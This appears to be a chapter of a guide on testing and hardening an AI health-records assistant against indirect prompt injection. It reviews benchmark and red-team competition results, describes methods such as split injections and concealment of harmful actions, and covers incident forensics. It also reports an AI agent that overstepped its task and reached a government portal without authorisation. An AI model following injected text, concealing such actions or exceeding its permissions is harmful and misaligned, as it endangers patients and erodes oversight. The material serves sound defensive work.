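For the antibiotic task, the only allowed change is adding one new medicine with the right name and dose. The attack succeeded if the unauthorised changes include the one the attacker wanted. Any other unauthorised changes count as separate failures.

Developers also need to check the log of tool calls. If the model requests the deletion and the server refuses it, the record is safe only because the token's scopes are narrow. A developer who checked only the record might credit the model and later widen the scopes. The test software can also log each confirmation request and approve it automatically, which measures how often an attack gets as far as asking the patient for approval. Measuring how often patients would approve these requests requires a study with people.

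### What to measure

Three rates cover most of what the developer needs:

task completion = clean runs that completed the task ÷ all clean runs

attack success = attacked runs that reached the target ÷ all attacked runs

silent share = successful attacks that the answer left out ÷ all successful attacks

It is also worth measuring completion in the attacked runs, because an attack can ruin the patient's task without reaching its target.

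Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *INFUSE* why a single rate isn't enough. They ran 19 models on 40 tasks, with and without injected instructions drawn from 56 attacks, and collected 26,220 attacked runs with no added defence. Their agents worked in a command line, and the injections were in places such as files, settings and program output instead of web pages. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and software separately checked for concrete traces, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server.

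| Model | Attack success, model judge | Attack success, software checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
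| Average of all models | 19.6% | 15.4% | 63.2% | 51.3% |

GPT-5 completed almost every task under attack but also followed about a quarter of the injections. The researchers report that it often treated the injected instruction as a legitimate first step and carried it out along with the user's task. The attack may therefore have succeeded even when the patient is satisfied with the result.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate according to the model judge, but the researchers warn against treating this as evidence of resistance. A spending limit cut its runs short, so some may have ended before an attack could succeed. A weak model can also have a low rate without being resistant. In one of the tests in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Nemotron 3 Ultra followed only 4.6% of injections, but it completed only 21.7% of the tasks when there was no attack.

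The two measures of attack success also disagree in both directions. For Sonnet 4.6, the software checks counted more than three times as many successes as the judge. Either could be wrong in a given run, but Nguyen and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with people's and found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks. Its agreement with the human consensus was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A committee of three models from different companies reached 0.92.

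For changes to the record, a developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking the record directly, for example to see whether an allergy entry is there. Dangerous advice leaves no trace in the record, so someone has to read the answers. If there are too many for clinicians to read, a committee of models could sort them first, and clinicians could then check the answers it flagged and a sample of those it passed.

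The assistant's answer may report the deletion plainly, leave it out, or describe it falsely, for example as routine maintenance, so a yes or no is not enough to record whether it told the patient. A patient can act on a plain report. A false description is worse than an omission, because a patient who notices the missing entry may accept the explanation.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

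Gray Swan ran a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, that tested concealment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design it, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model.

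Each scenario began with a conversation in which a user had already given the agent an ordinary task. The participant wrote text for one marked place in an email, file, web page or other outside source. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls before answering. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the answer on up to three criteria, which always included not revealing the injection or the action.

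In one scenario, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker wanted the assistant to post a one-star review instead and tell the user that the five-star review was online. Seven of the 41 scenarios were scored only on the agent's action, so an attack in those scenarios could count as successful even if the agent's answer revealed it.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also varied with the kind of agent:

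| Kind of agent | Scenarios | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, including healthcare tools | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Computer use, through screenshots and clicks | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

The example assistant reads and writes the record through tools, so the first row is the closest match. An agent that clicks through a patient portal is closer to the second row. The average for computer use combines very different results for individual models. In that setting, attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% of the time against Opus 4.5. The intervals are narrow because there were so many attempts, but they don't account for the choice of scenarios. Different scenarios could have produced quite different averages.

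#### What counts as an attempt

The denominator in these rates is every conversation in which a participant tried an attack, including early drafts never submitted for judging. Across all models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts, and 12.8% of the submissions succeeded. The 3.2% figure reflects the effort of searching for an attack, while the 12.8% figure is closer to the success rate of attacks that someone thought good enough to use.

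An attacker who plans to publish a page would also discard the failures first. The developer should therefore ask what share of scenarios an attacker could break at all. For Opus 4.5, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35.1%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, they broke every scenario in which those models took part. (These shares leave out four scenarios from a pilot round.)

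#### What the concealment rule leaves out

The Arena's attack success rates understate how often agents take the harmful action, because its usual rule also requires the agent to conceal what it did. If an agent deletes an allergy from a patient's record and then mentions the deletion, the attack counts as a failure under that rule.

The paper's figures allow a rough correction. When Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its answer met the remaining criteria in 23.7% of cases. Its success rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts:

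0.5% ÷ 0.237 ≈ 2.1%

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an action rate of about 16%, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the answer. The other 47% did not necessarily warn the user, because some scenarios also required a convincing false reason for the action, and an answer could fail for lacking one while still hiding the attack.

Among the three Claude models, those that resisted more attacks were also less likely to pass the check on the answer once they had acted on an attack. Haiku 4.5 passed in 41.9% of those cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 37.1%. The pattern doesn't hold across companies, so a developer can't infer from a low attack success rate that the assistant will disclose the attacks that succeed.

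#### How realistic the attackers were

Participants knew far more than most attackers would. They could see the whole conversation before writing their text, they knew which tool call they had to trigger, and they could watch the agent's response and try again. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some apply by default, and they describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn.

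These advantages are smaller than they seem for the example assistant. An attacker who writes a page about warfarin and a common antibiotic can guess the patient's request fairly well, can learn the assistant's tools by signing up for an account, and doesn't need the allergy's identifier. A more important difference is that the Arena tested models without the filters a product may include, so the developer should run the test both with and without each safeguard.

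The upper bound also applies only to a single turn, because the Arena didn't test attacks that build up over several steps. A health assistant that opens five pages to answer one question gives an attacker more than one chance to influence it. Most models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. In a later rerun of saved attacks, reasoning reduced the success rate against Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%, but that result covers only one model.

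Newer models have since replaced most of these. Reflection lists five further rounds of the Arena between early 2026 and August, with scenarios about irreversible harms such as destroying data. Gray Swan has since started a three-week challenge against complete agent products, which are closer to what a patient uses. Until developers have comparable results for the model they plan to use, the original rates are most useful as examples of what a determined crowd of attackers can achieve.

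### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. They could type their attacks directly to the agent or plant them in outside data.

| Kind of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
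| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Carrying out a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks did best at causing disclosures and unauthorised actions, the most serious failures for a health assistant. But the comparison isn't controlled, because participants chose their own methods and the two columns cover different mixes of scenarios. The medical agents that Chen and colleagues tested generally failed more often under direct attack. Which type of attack works better seems to depend on the scenario and the attacker's skill.

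In the published example of the competition's medical scenario, the attacker is the user, who persuades a medical assistant over several messages to open and disclose another patient's records. Hospitals should worry about this attack, but it isn't evidence about web pages, because it involves no instruction injected into a page. The patient whom the health assistant serves also has no reason to attempt it.

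These rates are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from early 2025 or before. They also have a different denominator from the Arena's, so the fall from 27.1% to 4.82% doesn't measure how much models improved. The more lasting finding is that most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts when the organisers repeatedly ran the best of the attacks they had saved.

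### Attacks that a fixed list of tests would miss

Many tests use one prepared set of injected instructions, which makes models easy to compare, but the result applies only to attacks of that kind. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, used a single template in which the injected text was written to look like a message from the user. With no defence in the developer's instructions, Beam followed the injected instructions in 3.1% of 949 runs on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 runs on another. For another model, Inkling 1T, the rates were 43.4% and 45.4%.

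Reflection then added a short policy to the developer's instructions, telling the agent to treat tool results as data. Beam's rates fell to 0.3% and 0%, with almost no change in completed tasks. Inkling's fell to 1.1% and 4.6%. This is a good way to test a safeguard because only the policy changed between the two sets of runs. But Reflection says the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the policy, and such attackers have defeated similar defences before.

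Nguyen and colleagues tested explicit instructions of this kind against a wider range of attacks, on tasks they chose because agents did badly on them. Average attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The effect on task completion varied much more between models, with completion rising by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and falling by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. A developer who adds a safety instruction should therefore repeat the clean runs as well as the attacked ones.

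A prepared list may also contain only complete instructions, which are the easiest kind for a filter to recognise. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested injections split into parts that look incomplete when read separately. Across seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack, these attacks succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average, against 32.8% for the main comparison, which kept the instruction in one piece. The split version did better on every model, and it could also work when the parts arrived in separate tool results. A health assistant that screens each page on its own might therefore pass several pages that are harmful only in combination.

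Those rates are high partly because the researchers' software could run the target agent many times and improve each attack. They show what a well-equipped attacker might achieve, not what an average malicious page does. Since such attackers exist, a developer should include some split instructions in the test and also run them through the page filter.

Syros and colleagues automate the search for attacks on web agents. Their tool, MUZZLE, first observes the agent doing an ordinary task, then looks for places on the visited pages where injected text would have most effect, and revises its attempts when they fail. It found 44 attacks with ten aims on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another. An attack on a portal user would also have to cross applications, from a stranger's page in one tab to the patient's record in another. The 44 is a count of attacks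 found, so it can't be converted into a success rate.

None of the rates above measures the whole path from an injected instruction to a changed record entry. The Arena's scenarios come closest, and at least one of its attacks was meant to cancel a medical appointment, but its published averages mix healthcare with shopping, finance and home automation. A developer could test the whole path by connecting a record server like the one in *PhysicianBench* to websites like those in The Zoo.

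### Why a score may not carry over

Choosing the model with the best published score does not replace these tests, because the score may not hold in other software. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent they used for their main tests, and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again.

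Part of that drop is chance, because an attack that works once may fail the next time even in the same agent. The rest presumably comes from the software around the model, such as its tools and built-in instructions. The test doesn't show that the commercial agents are safer overall, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked. But the most vulnerable models in Mini-SWE-Agent weren't always the ones on which the replayed attacks worked most often, so a ranking of models in one agent may not hold in another. A small developer's own agent could also do worse than the one in the benchmark.

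Model rankings also differ between benchmarks. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ranked twelve models on each of four safety benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, only one of which was prompt injection, and a model can refuse harmful requests from its user but still obey instructions on a web page. The result is a good reason not to accept a general "safety score" as evidence about injections.

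Models also don't seem to become more careful when the task signals danger. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded about as often in one of the security tasks (49.1%) as in technical writing, the task with the highest success rate (51.6%). A developer therefore can't count on a model being more careful because it is handling a medical record.

### From a success rate to a risk

A rate of 0.5% sounds small. Suppose that assistants read injected pages on 100 separate occasions, and that each has an independent 0.5% chance of following the instruction. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

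1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The same calculation for other rates and numbers of exposures gives:

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (lowest in the Arena) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 4.82% (tool use in the Arena) | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

An exposure here means that the agent reads a page containing an injected instruction aimed at it, which happens far less often than opening a page. At the background rate of about 0.2% per patient per year, reaching 100 exposures in a year would take about 48,000 patients, but an injected page written for people on warfarin could expose 100 assistants in an afternoon.

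#### Why the exposures aren't independent

Assistants that run on the same model and read the same page tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose, for example, that 1% of malicious pages work half the time and the other 99% never work. The average success rate would be 0.5%.

If 100 assistants each read a different malicious page, the chance of at least one success is 39%, as before. If they all read the same page, there is a 99% chance that the page is useless and nobody is harmed, and a 1% chance that it works and about 50 patients lose their allergy entry. The expected number of victims is 0.5 in both cases, but the first developer would probably see only an isolated failure, if any, while the second would see either no failures or about 50.

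The Arena's saved attacks suggest that real pages are closer to the second case. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Another group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Good attacks are therefore rare, but an attacker who has one can reuse it against many models and in many scenarios.

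Attacks that had succeeded against a model didn't always succeed again when rerun on it, although for the Claude and GPT families they did at least half the time. A developer should therefore run each test page several times, because a page that works half the time has an even chance of looking harmless in a single run.

#### Why the rate won't stay fixed

Attackers also replace pages that fail with copies of those that work, so their success rate can rise even if the assistant doesn't change. In the Arena, successes against most models rose roughly in line with attempts, but against several models they rose more steeply for a while, possibly because participants had found an effective method. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rates depend heavily on a few skilled people.

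A second measure handles this better than the average does. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, makes up to 200 attempts in each scenario, and Reflection reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In several areas of testing, including prompt injection, single attempts on Beam rarely worked, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. The share of attempts is the better guide to untargeted pages, while the share of scenarios is more relevant to an attacker writing one page for people on warfarin.

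### What a clean result shows

Suppose the developer runs 600 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, the developer asks which rate *p* would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%

If no attack succeeds in *n* independent runs, the upper 95% bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A clean result in 600 runs therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent exposures is 39%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer needs 3,000 clean runs.

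Several models had no failures in Reflection's tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, followed none of the injections in 949 runs on one benchmark and 560 on the other. Reflection warns that 0% is "not a zero failure rate", and the upper bounds on the model's failure rate for the two benchmarks are about 0.3% and 0.5%. These bounds apply only to the one template Reflection used.

The rule assumes that all the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same page aren't. Survey researchers use a correction for this kind of problem. If each page gets *m* runs, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one page are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the effective number of runs is roughly:

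n_effective = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 60 pages, 10 runs each and an invented ρ of 0.5, the 600 runs give only about as much information as 109 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to about 2.7%. Once each page has had a few runs, writing more pages is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones.

Repeating the tests can't cover attacks that the developer didn't think of. It helps to have outsiders write some of the test pages and to keep part of the set hidden from the people who build the defences. If they adjust the page filter until it catches every test page, that result is weak evidence that it will catch new ones.

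The acceptable result depends on the harm. If the token has no permission to delete allergies, the test should produce no deletions, and even one means that the server or the token is misconfigured. The developer should find that fault before release, not average it into a rate. Permissions can't rule out dangerous advice, so the developer has to compare the rate of bad answers under attack with the rate in clean runs, and decide with clinicians whether the difference is small enough for people who take warfarin.

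The developer also has to repeat the test whenever the model, the tools, the page conversion or the scopes change. A vendor may update a model without changing the name that the developer's software uses, so the developer should do a small set of clean and attacked runs every night. If the results shift without any change on the developer's side, the model has probably changed, and the developer should repeat the full test.

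## Finding and undoing changes to the record

Suppose an instruction injected through a web page gets past every safeguard, and the example assistant deletes the penicillin allergy on 3 March. On 24 March, a pharmacist checks the patient's allergies and finds no entry for penicillin. The developer and the clinic have to restore the entry, find out what removed it, and check whether the same page affected anyone else. How much they can find out depends mainly on what the developer's software saved on 3 March.

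### What to log in advance

The record server can log the deletion, but it never receives the web page or the patient's request. The developer has to save those separately.

| What to save | Details | Use after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's request | Exact words and time | Establishes whether the patient asked for the change |
| Every page the agent read | Address, time, the original page and the converted text that entered the context | Preserves the injected instruction |
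| Every tool call | Inputs, result and order, including calls that failed | Shows what the agent did after it read the page |
| Confirmation requests | The text on the screen and the person's answer | Shows whether anyone approved the change |
| The set-up | Model version, developer's instructions, tools and scopes | Allows the developer to rerun the session |
| Memory | Each saved note and the session it came from | Helps to find planted notes |

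A stored copy of the page is much more useful than its address alone, because the attacker may have changed the page by 24 March or may show the instruction only to AI agents. The developer needs both the converted text, which is what the model read, and the original code, which can show that someone hid the instruction from human visitors.

Storage is cheap enough for this. At 260 pages per patient per year and an assumed 1 MB per page, 10,000 patients would generate about 2.6 TB a year. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the logs contain diagnoses and the developer may need to keep them for years in case a deletion goes unnoticed that long. The developer could keep logs of sessions that changed the record for longer than the rest, but would then have less evidence if an old leak were discovered.

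All these items need a shared session identifier. FHIR has an optional request header that lets the app send an identifier to the record server, so an investigator can match the app's logs with the server's. The agent must have no tool for editing the logs, or an injected instruction could make it remove the evidence.

The log shows the order of events but doesn't prove what caused the deletion, because anything the agent read beforehand could have influenced it. In a system like CaMeL, the investigator can use the source labels to rule out some of that material.

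### How FHIR records the deletion

FHIR has three ways to record a change, and each preserves something different.

| Record | What it can hold about the allergy | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AuditEvent | The time of the deletion, the entry's identifier and who took part | The web page and the patient's words |
| Provenance | Who created or changed the entry, and from what sources | Often missing for a deletion |
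| Version history | The entry as it stood before the deletion | The reason for the change |

An AuditEvent is a log entry about something that happened on a system. *Resource AuditEvent*, part of HL7's FHIR standard, assigns the code D to deletions and recommends that the entry point to the specific version of the data involved. Servers would not generally let anyone update or delete an AuditEvent. The raw entries are meant for security and records staff, so the patient would probably have to ask the clinic for a report based on them.

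HL7 expects both the app and the server to log the same event, and treats missing or conflicting entries as a possible sign of a security problem. If the server logged a deletion that doesn't appear in the assistant's log, the investigator should suspect a stolen token before suspecting prompt injection from a web page.

Provenance describes how an entry reached its current state. The app that makes the change usually prepares the Provenance, whereas the server that receives the request often creates the AuditEvent. Provenance is more useful for the new antibiotic than for the deleted allergy. The assistant can attach a note that it added the medicine for the patient and took the dose from the pharmacy label.

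Version history is the most useful of the three for repairs. A FHIR server can number each version of an entry and keep the old ones, so someone with permission can retrieve the allergy as it was on 2 March. But the standard doesn't require servers to keep old versions or to show them to a patient's app. Before launch, the developer should check whether the server does both and, if it doesn't, have the app save a copy of every entry before changing it.

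### Naming the agent separately

The assistant used the patient's token to delete the allergy entry. If the server's log records only whose token was used, the deletion looks the same as one the patient made by hand.

An AuditEvent can name several participants. FHIR calls each of them an "agent", whether it is a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word is broader there than in "AI agent". HL7 provides for separate entries for the user and the application. A good log entry for the deletion would contain this information, in simplified form:

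```
action:    D (delete)
recorded:  3 March, 14:07
patient:   the example patient
agent 1:   the patient (token holder)
agent 2:   the health assistant (software)
entity:    penicillin allergy, version 2
```

Older systems may record less, because many still use Release 4 of FHIR and HL7's list of changes shows that the identity of a participant became mandatory only in Release 5. HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)*, a draft of the next release, keeps the same basic structure of participants and data. IHE, an organisation that writes guides to using health-data standards, is also working on a common format, and its draft in *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* (2025) includes a minimal template for recording the use of an access token.

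The app's name in the log may still not be enough to tell whether the AI agent made a change. Many apps let the patient edit the record by hand as well as by asking the agent, and the server may log both kinds of edit under the app's name. The developer can avoid this by registering the agent with the provider as a separate application, with its own identity and narrower scopes.

If the agent works in a browser logged in to the patient portal, the agent's own log may be the only evidence of whether the agent or the user clicked.

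When a log entry names both the patient and the assistant, an investigator can use it to find the session log that holds the patient's request and the stored pages. The entry alone doesn't show who wanted the deletion.

### Working through the deleted allergy

The missing allergy that the pharmacist discovered is an immediate danger, so the patient should call the clinic the same day to have it put back on the list. The clinic can do that without knowing why the allergy is missing, and the rest of the work can proceed in the meantime.

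#### Stopping the agent

The developer stops the assistant's running tasks and revokes its tokens. The app usually holds an access token and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. Revoking the refresh token prevents this, but some servers still accept the existing access token until it expires, often for up to an hour, so the provider may also have to block the app. If the assistant is a browser agent, the patient should log out of the portal on every device.

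Revoking the tokens also ends the developer's access to the record. To investigate, the developer needs the clinic's help or a new, read-only token that the agent can't use. The developer should save a copy of the assistant's history and memory before anyone clears them.

#### Finding every session that read the page

The developer then searches every user's stored pages, first by address and then by the injected text, since attackers reuse successful wording on other pages. The search should include search engine summaries and anything a helper agent passed on, because the instruction can reach the main agent without the full page.

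The agent probably followed the injected instruction in only some of the sessions where it read the page, but the developer has to check all of them to find out which. Software can do this by comparing each patient's request with the tool calls the agent then made.

#### Listing the changes

For each session, the developer lists every change the agent made after the page entered its context. If the page was result *o*ᵢ, the suspect actions are:

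suspect actions = all *a*ⱼ with *j* > *i*, plus actions in later sessions that loaded a memory saved after the page

In the example, the assistant deleted the allergy and then added the antibiotic. The patient asked for the second change, but it is still suspect because the page could have altered the dose.

The developer should also check every message the agent sent and every address it opened after reading the page, because the attacker may have had a second aim, such as getting the agent to send them the medication list.

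#### Restoring the right versions

Restoring the whole record to its state on 2 March would bring back the allergy entry but erase the record of three weeks of care. The clinic should instead go through the later changes one by one.

| Date | Change | Made by | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Penicillin allergy deleted | Assistant | Restore the last version |
| 3 March | Antibiotic added | Assistant | Keep, after checking the dose against the label |
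| 10 March | High INR result added | Laboratory | Keep |
| 12 March | Warfarin dose lowered | Doctor | Keep |
| 17 March | "No known allergies" added | Nurse | Correct |

The last change is the easiest to get wrong because the nurse entered it in good faith after seeing an empty allergy list. It therefore has a trustworthy author and no connection to the web page. If the clinic restores the allergy but leaves this entry alone, the record will contradict itself. Investigators have to look for entries that people based on the false record as well as the changes the agent made.

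FHIR allows a server to restore a deleted entry under its old identifier when the server receives an update to that entry, but doesn't require this. If the server doesn't support it, the clinic has to create a new entry and repair any links to the old one. A clinician should confirm the restored allergy, and its Provenance should name that clinician and the version they used. Marking a false entry as "entered in error" is better than deleting it, because other systems can then receive the correction.

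Edited entries need more care. Suppose the assistant had marked the warfarin as stopped, and a doctor had then edited the same prescription. For each field, the clinic can compare the value before the attack, the value the agent wrote and the current one:

- If the current value is still the one the agent wrote, restore the earlier value.
- If someone has changed it since, ask a clinician to decide.

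The request to restore an entry can also include the number of the version the clinic expects to replace. A server that supports this check will refuse the request if the entry has changed since that version. The agent should not take part in the repair, because its context or memory may still contain the injected instruction.

#### Tracing the copies

By 24 March, other hospitals, the pharmacy and the patient's other apps may have copied the allergy list. Some of these systems will have copied the deletion. Others may accept only new and changed entries, so they still list the penicillin allergy and can help confirm what the deleted entry contained. After restoring the entry, the clinic should check that the next data exchange doesn't remove it again.

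An investigator can use the server's AuditEvents to identify who fetched the list between 3 and 24 March. HL7 recommends logging a search request without its results, to avoid duplicating sensitive data, and repeating the search later if someone needs the results. But repeating the search after the repair would return the restored allergy, so the investigator also needs the version history for 10 March to find out what a doctor saw that day.

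#### Telling clinicians

The clinic should contact everyone who opened the allergy list during those three weeks, starting with anyone who prescribed for the patient. The message should give the missing allergy, the dates of the gap and any prescription that needs checking. If the patient has a current penicillin prescription, someone should phone them at once. The clinic should also check repeat prescriptions, because a doctor may have approved one during the gap that the patient won't collect until April.

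#### Clearing the memory

If the assistant has a memory, the developer deletes every note saved after the page entered the context, along with later notes that drew on them, since a planted note can restart the attack. The developer does the same with saved conversations and summaries if the assistant can load them again. The developer then adds the page to the test set and tests the repaired assistant on it before issuing a new token, this time without permission to delete. Saving changes as drafts would also have kept the deletion out of the provider's record.

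### Telling an injection from an error

The page's presence in the log doesn't prove that it caused the deletion. The model might have made a mistake, for example by reading a general statement that many recorded penicillin allergies turn out to be wrong and applying it to this patient. It might also have exceeded its task by tidying the allergy list before updating the medicines. A bug in the app or a request that the patient has forgotten could also have caused the deletion.

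| Evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The page contains an instruction that matches the deletion | Injection |
| The page has no instruction, and the model misread a fact or an identifier | Model error |
| The deletion was a step towards what the patient asked for, but beyond what they allowed | Overreach |
| The patient asked for it in an earlier message | A genuine request |
| The assistant's log contains no such call | A stolen token, another app or a faulty log |

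The developer can test the first explanation by rerunning the session in a safe copy of the system. Half the runs use the stored page, and the other half use the same page with only the suspected instruction removed. If the assistant deletes the allergy in 14 of 20 runs with the instruction and none of 20 without it, the instruction almost certainly caused the deletion. Two of 20 against none would be weak evidence, because even if the instruction made no difference, both deletions would fall in the first group by chance about 24% of the time.

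These reruns require the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Asking the assistant why it deleted the entry is no substitute, because its answer may be a plausible explanation made up afterwards, and the attacker's text may still be in its context.

A tampered model could also mislead the investigators. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that health systems can mistake a fault planted in a model before release for an attack during use. Such a model might respond to an ordinary phrase on the page, so investigators should also test a different model, even if the two sets of runs clearly differ. If only the original model reacts to harmless text, the developer should investigate where that model came from.

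### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. Nobody has reported a prompt injection in this case.

OpenAI was running an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model had difficulty getting the information and then took unauthorised actions.

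That account fits overreach better than injection. The agent's actions served the question it was given, unlike the deletion of the penicillin allergy, which did nothing for the patient's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent had also tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency shortly before. This suggests that it was pursuing the same goal by different routes. But the explanation comes from OpenAI's own review, and an outside investigator would need the pages and tool calls to rule out an injection.

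Limits on network access and tool calls could stop an agent's unwanted actions whether or not a web page contained injected instructions, but a filter that removes such instructions would not help if no page contained any.

Both sides were slow to react:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
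| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister makes the incident public |

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began reviewing earlier agent runs and found the incident. The government had not noticed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. An agent's own logs can therefore be the only early evidence of an incident, but they are of little use if nobody reviews them for two months.

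OpenAI's account also changed. In its September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and described a small test file the model had created on the server. According to IT-Online, OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials and written files. OpenAI has consistently said that it found no access to patient records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's handling of it.

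A developer who discovers that the allergy was deleted should tell the clinic at once, say what is still unknown and correct the account later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

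### Legal duties after an incident

Laws on health data often focus on disclosure, so a deletion without a leak may not trigger a duty to notify anyone. Whether it does depends on where the developer operates and on whose behalf.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover a deletion without a leak? | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Most healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Yes, as a security incident | None for notifying patients |
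| HIPAA Breach Notification Rule (US) | The same organisations | Uncertain | 60 days to notify patients |
| FTC Health Breach Notification Rule (US) | Consumer health-record apps outside HIPAA, and their suppliers | Not by itself | 60 days to notify users |
| GDPR, Articles 32–34 (EU) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and those that process it for them | Yes, if it results from a breach of security | 72 hours to notify the regulator |

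#### HIPAA

HIPAA is the main US law on the privacy and security of health records. Its Security Rule's integrity standard requires organisations to protect electronic records from improper alteration or destruction. Another standard requires them to record and examine activity in systems that hold those records. The rule counts unauthorised modification or destruction as a security incident, so a clinic that learns of the deleted allergy must respond, limit the harm and document what happened.

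HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule defines a breach as acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health data that the privacy rules don't permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. The definition doesn't mention alteration, so a clinic could argue that a deletion alone needs no notice. A regulator could reply that the attacker "used" the record by controlling the assistant. If that use was impermissible, the rule presumes a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the data was compromised.

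When notice is due, the clinic must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also notify the US health department on the same timetable.

HIPAA usually doesn't bind the developer of an app that the patient chose independently. If a hospital hires the developer to provide the assistant to its patients, the developer becomes a "business associate" and HIPAA applies directly.

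#### The FTC rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a separate rule for companies that offer personal health records outside HIPAA. It probably covers the example assistant if the app keeps health data for the patient and can draw it from several sources. The rule defines a breach as the acquisition of identifiable health data without the person's authorisation, which includes unauthorised disclosure. Deleting an allergy entry without taking any data doesn't meet that definition.

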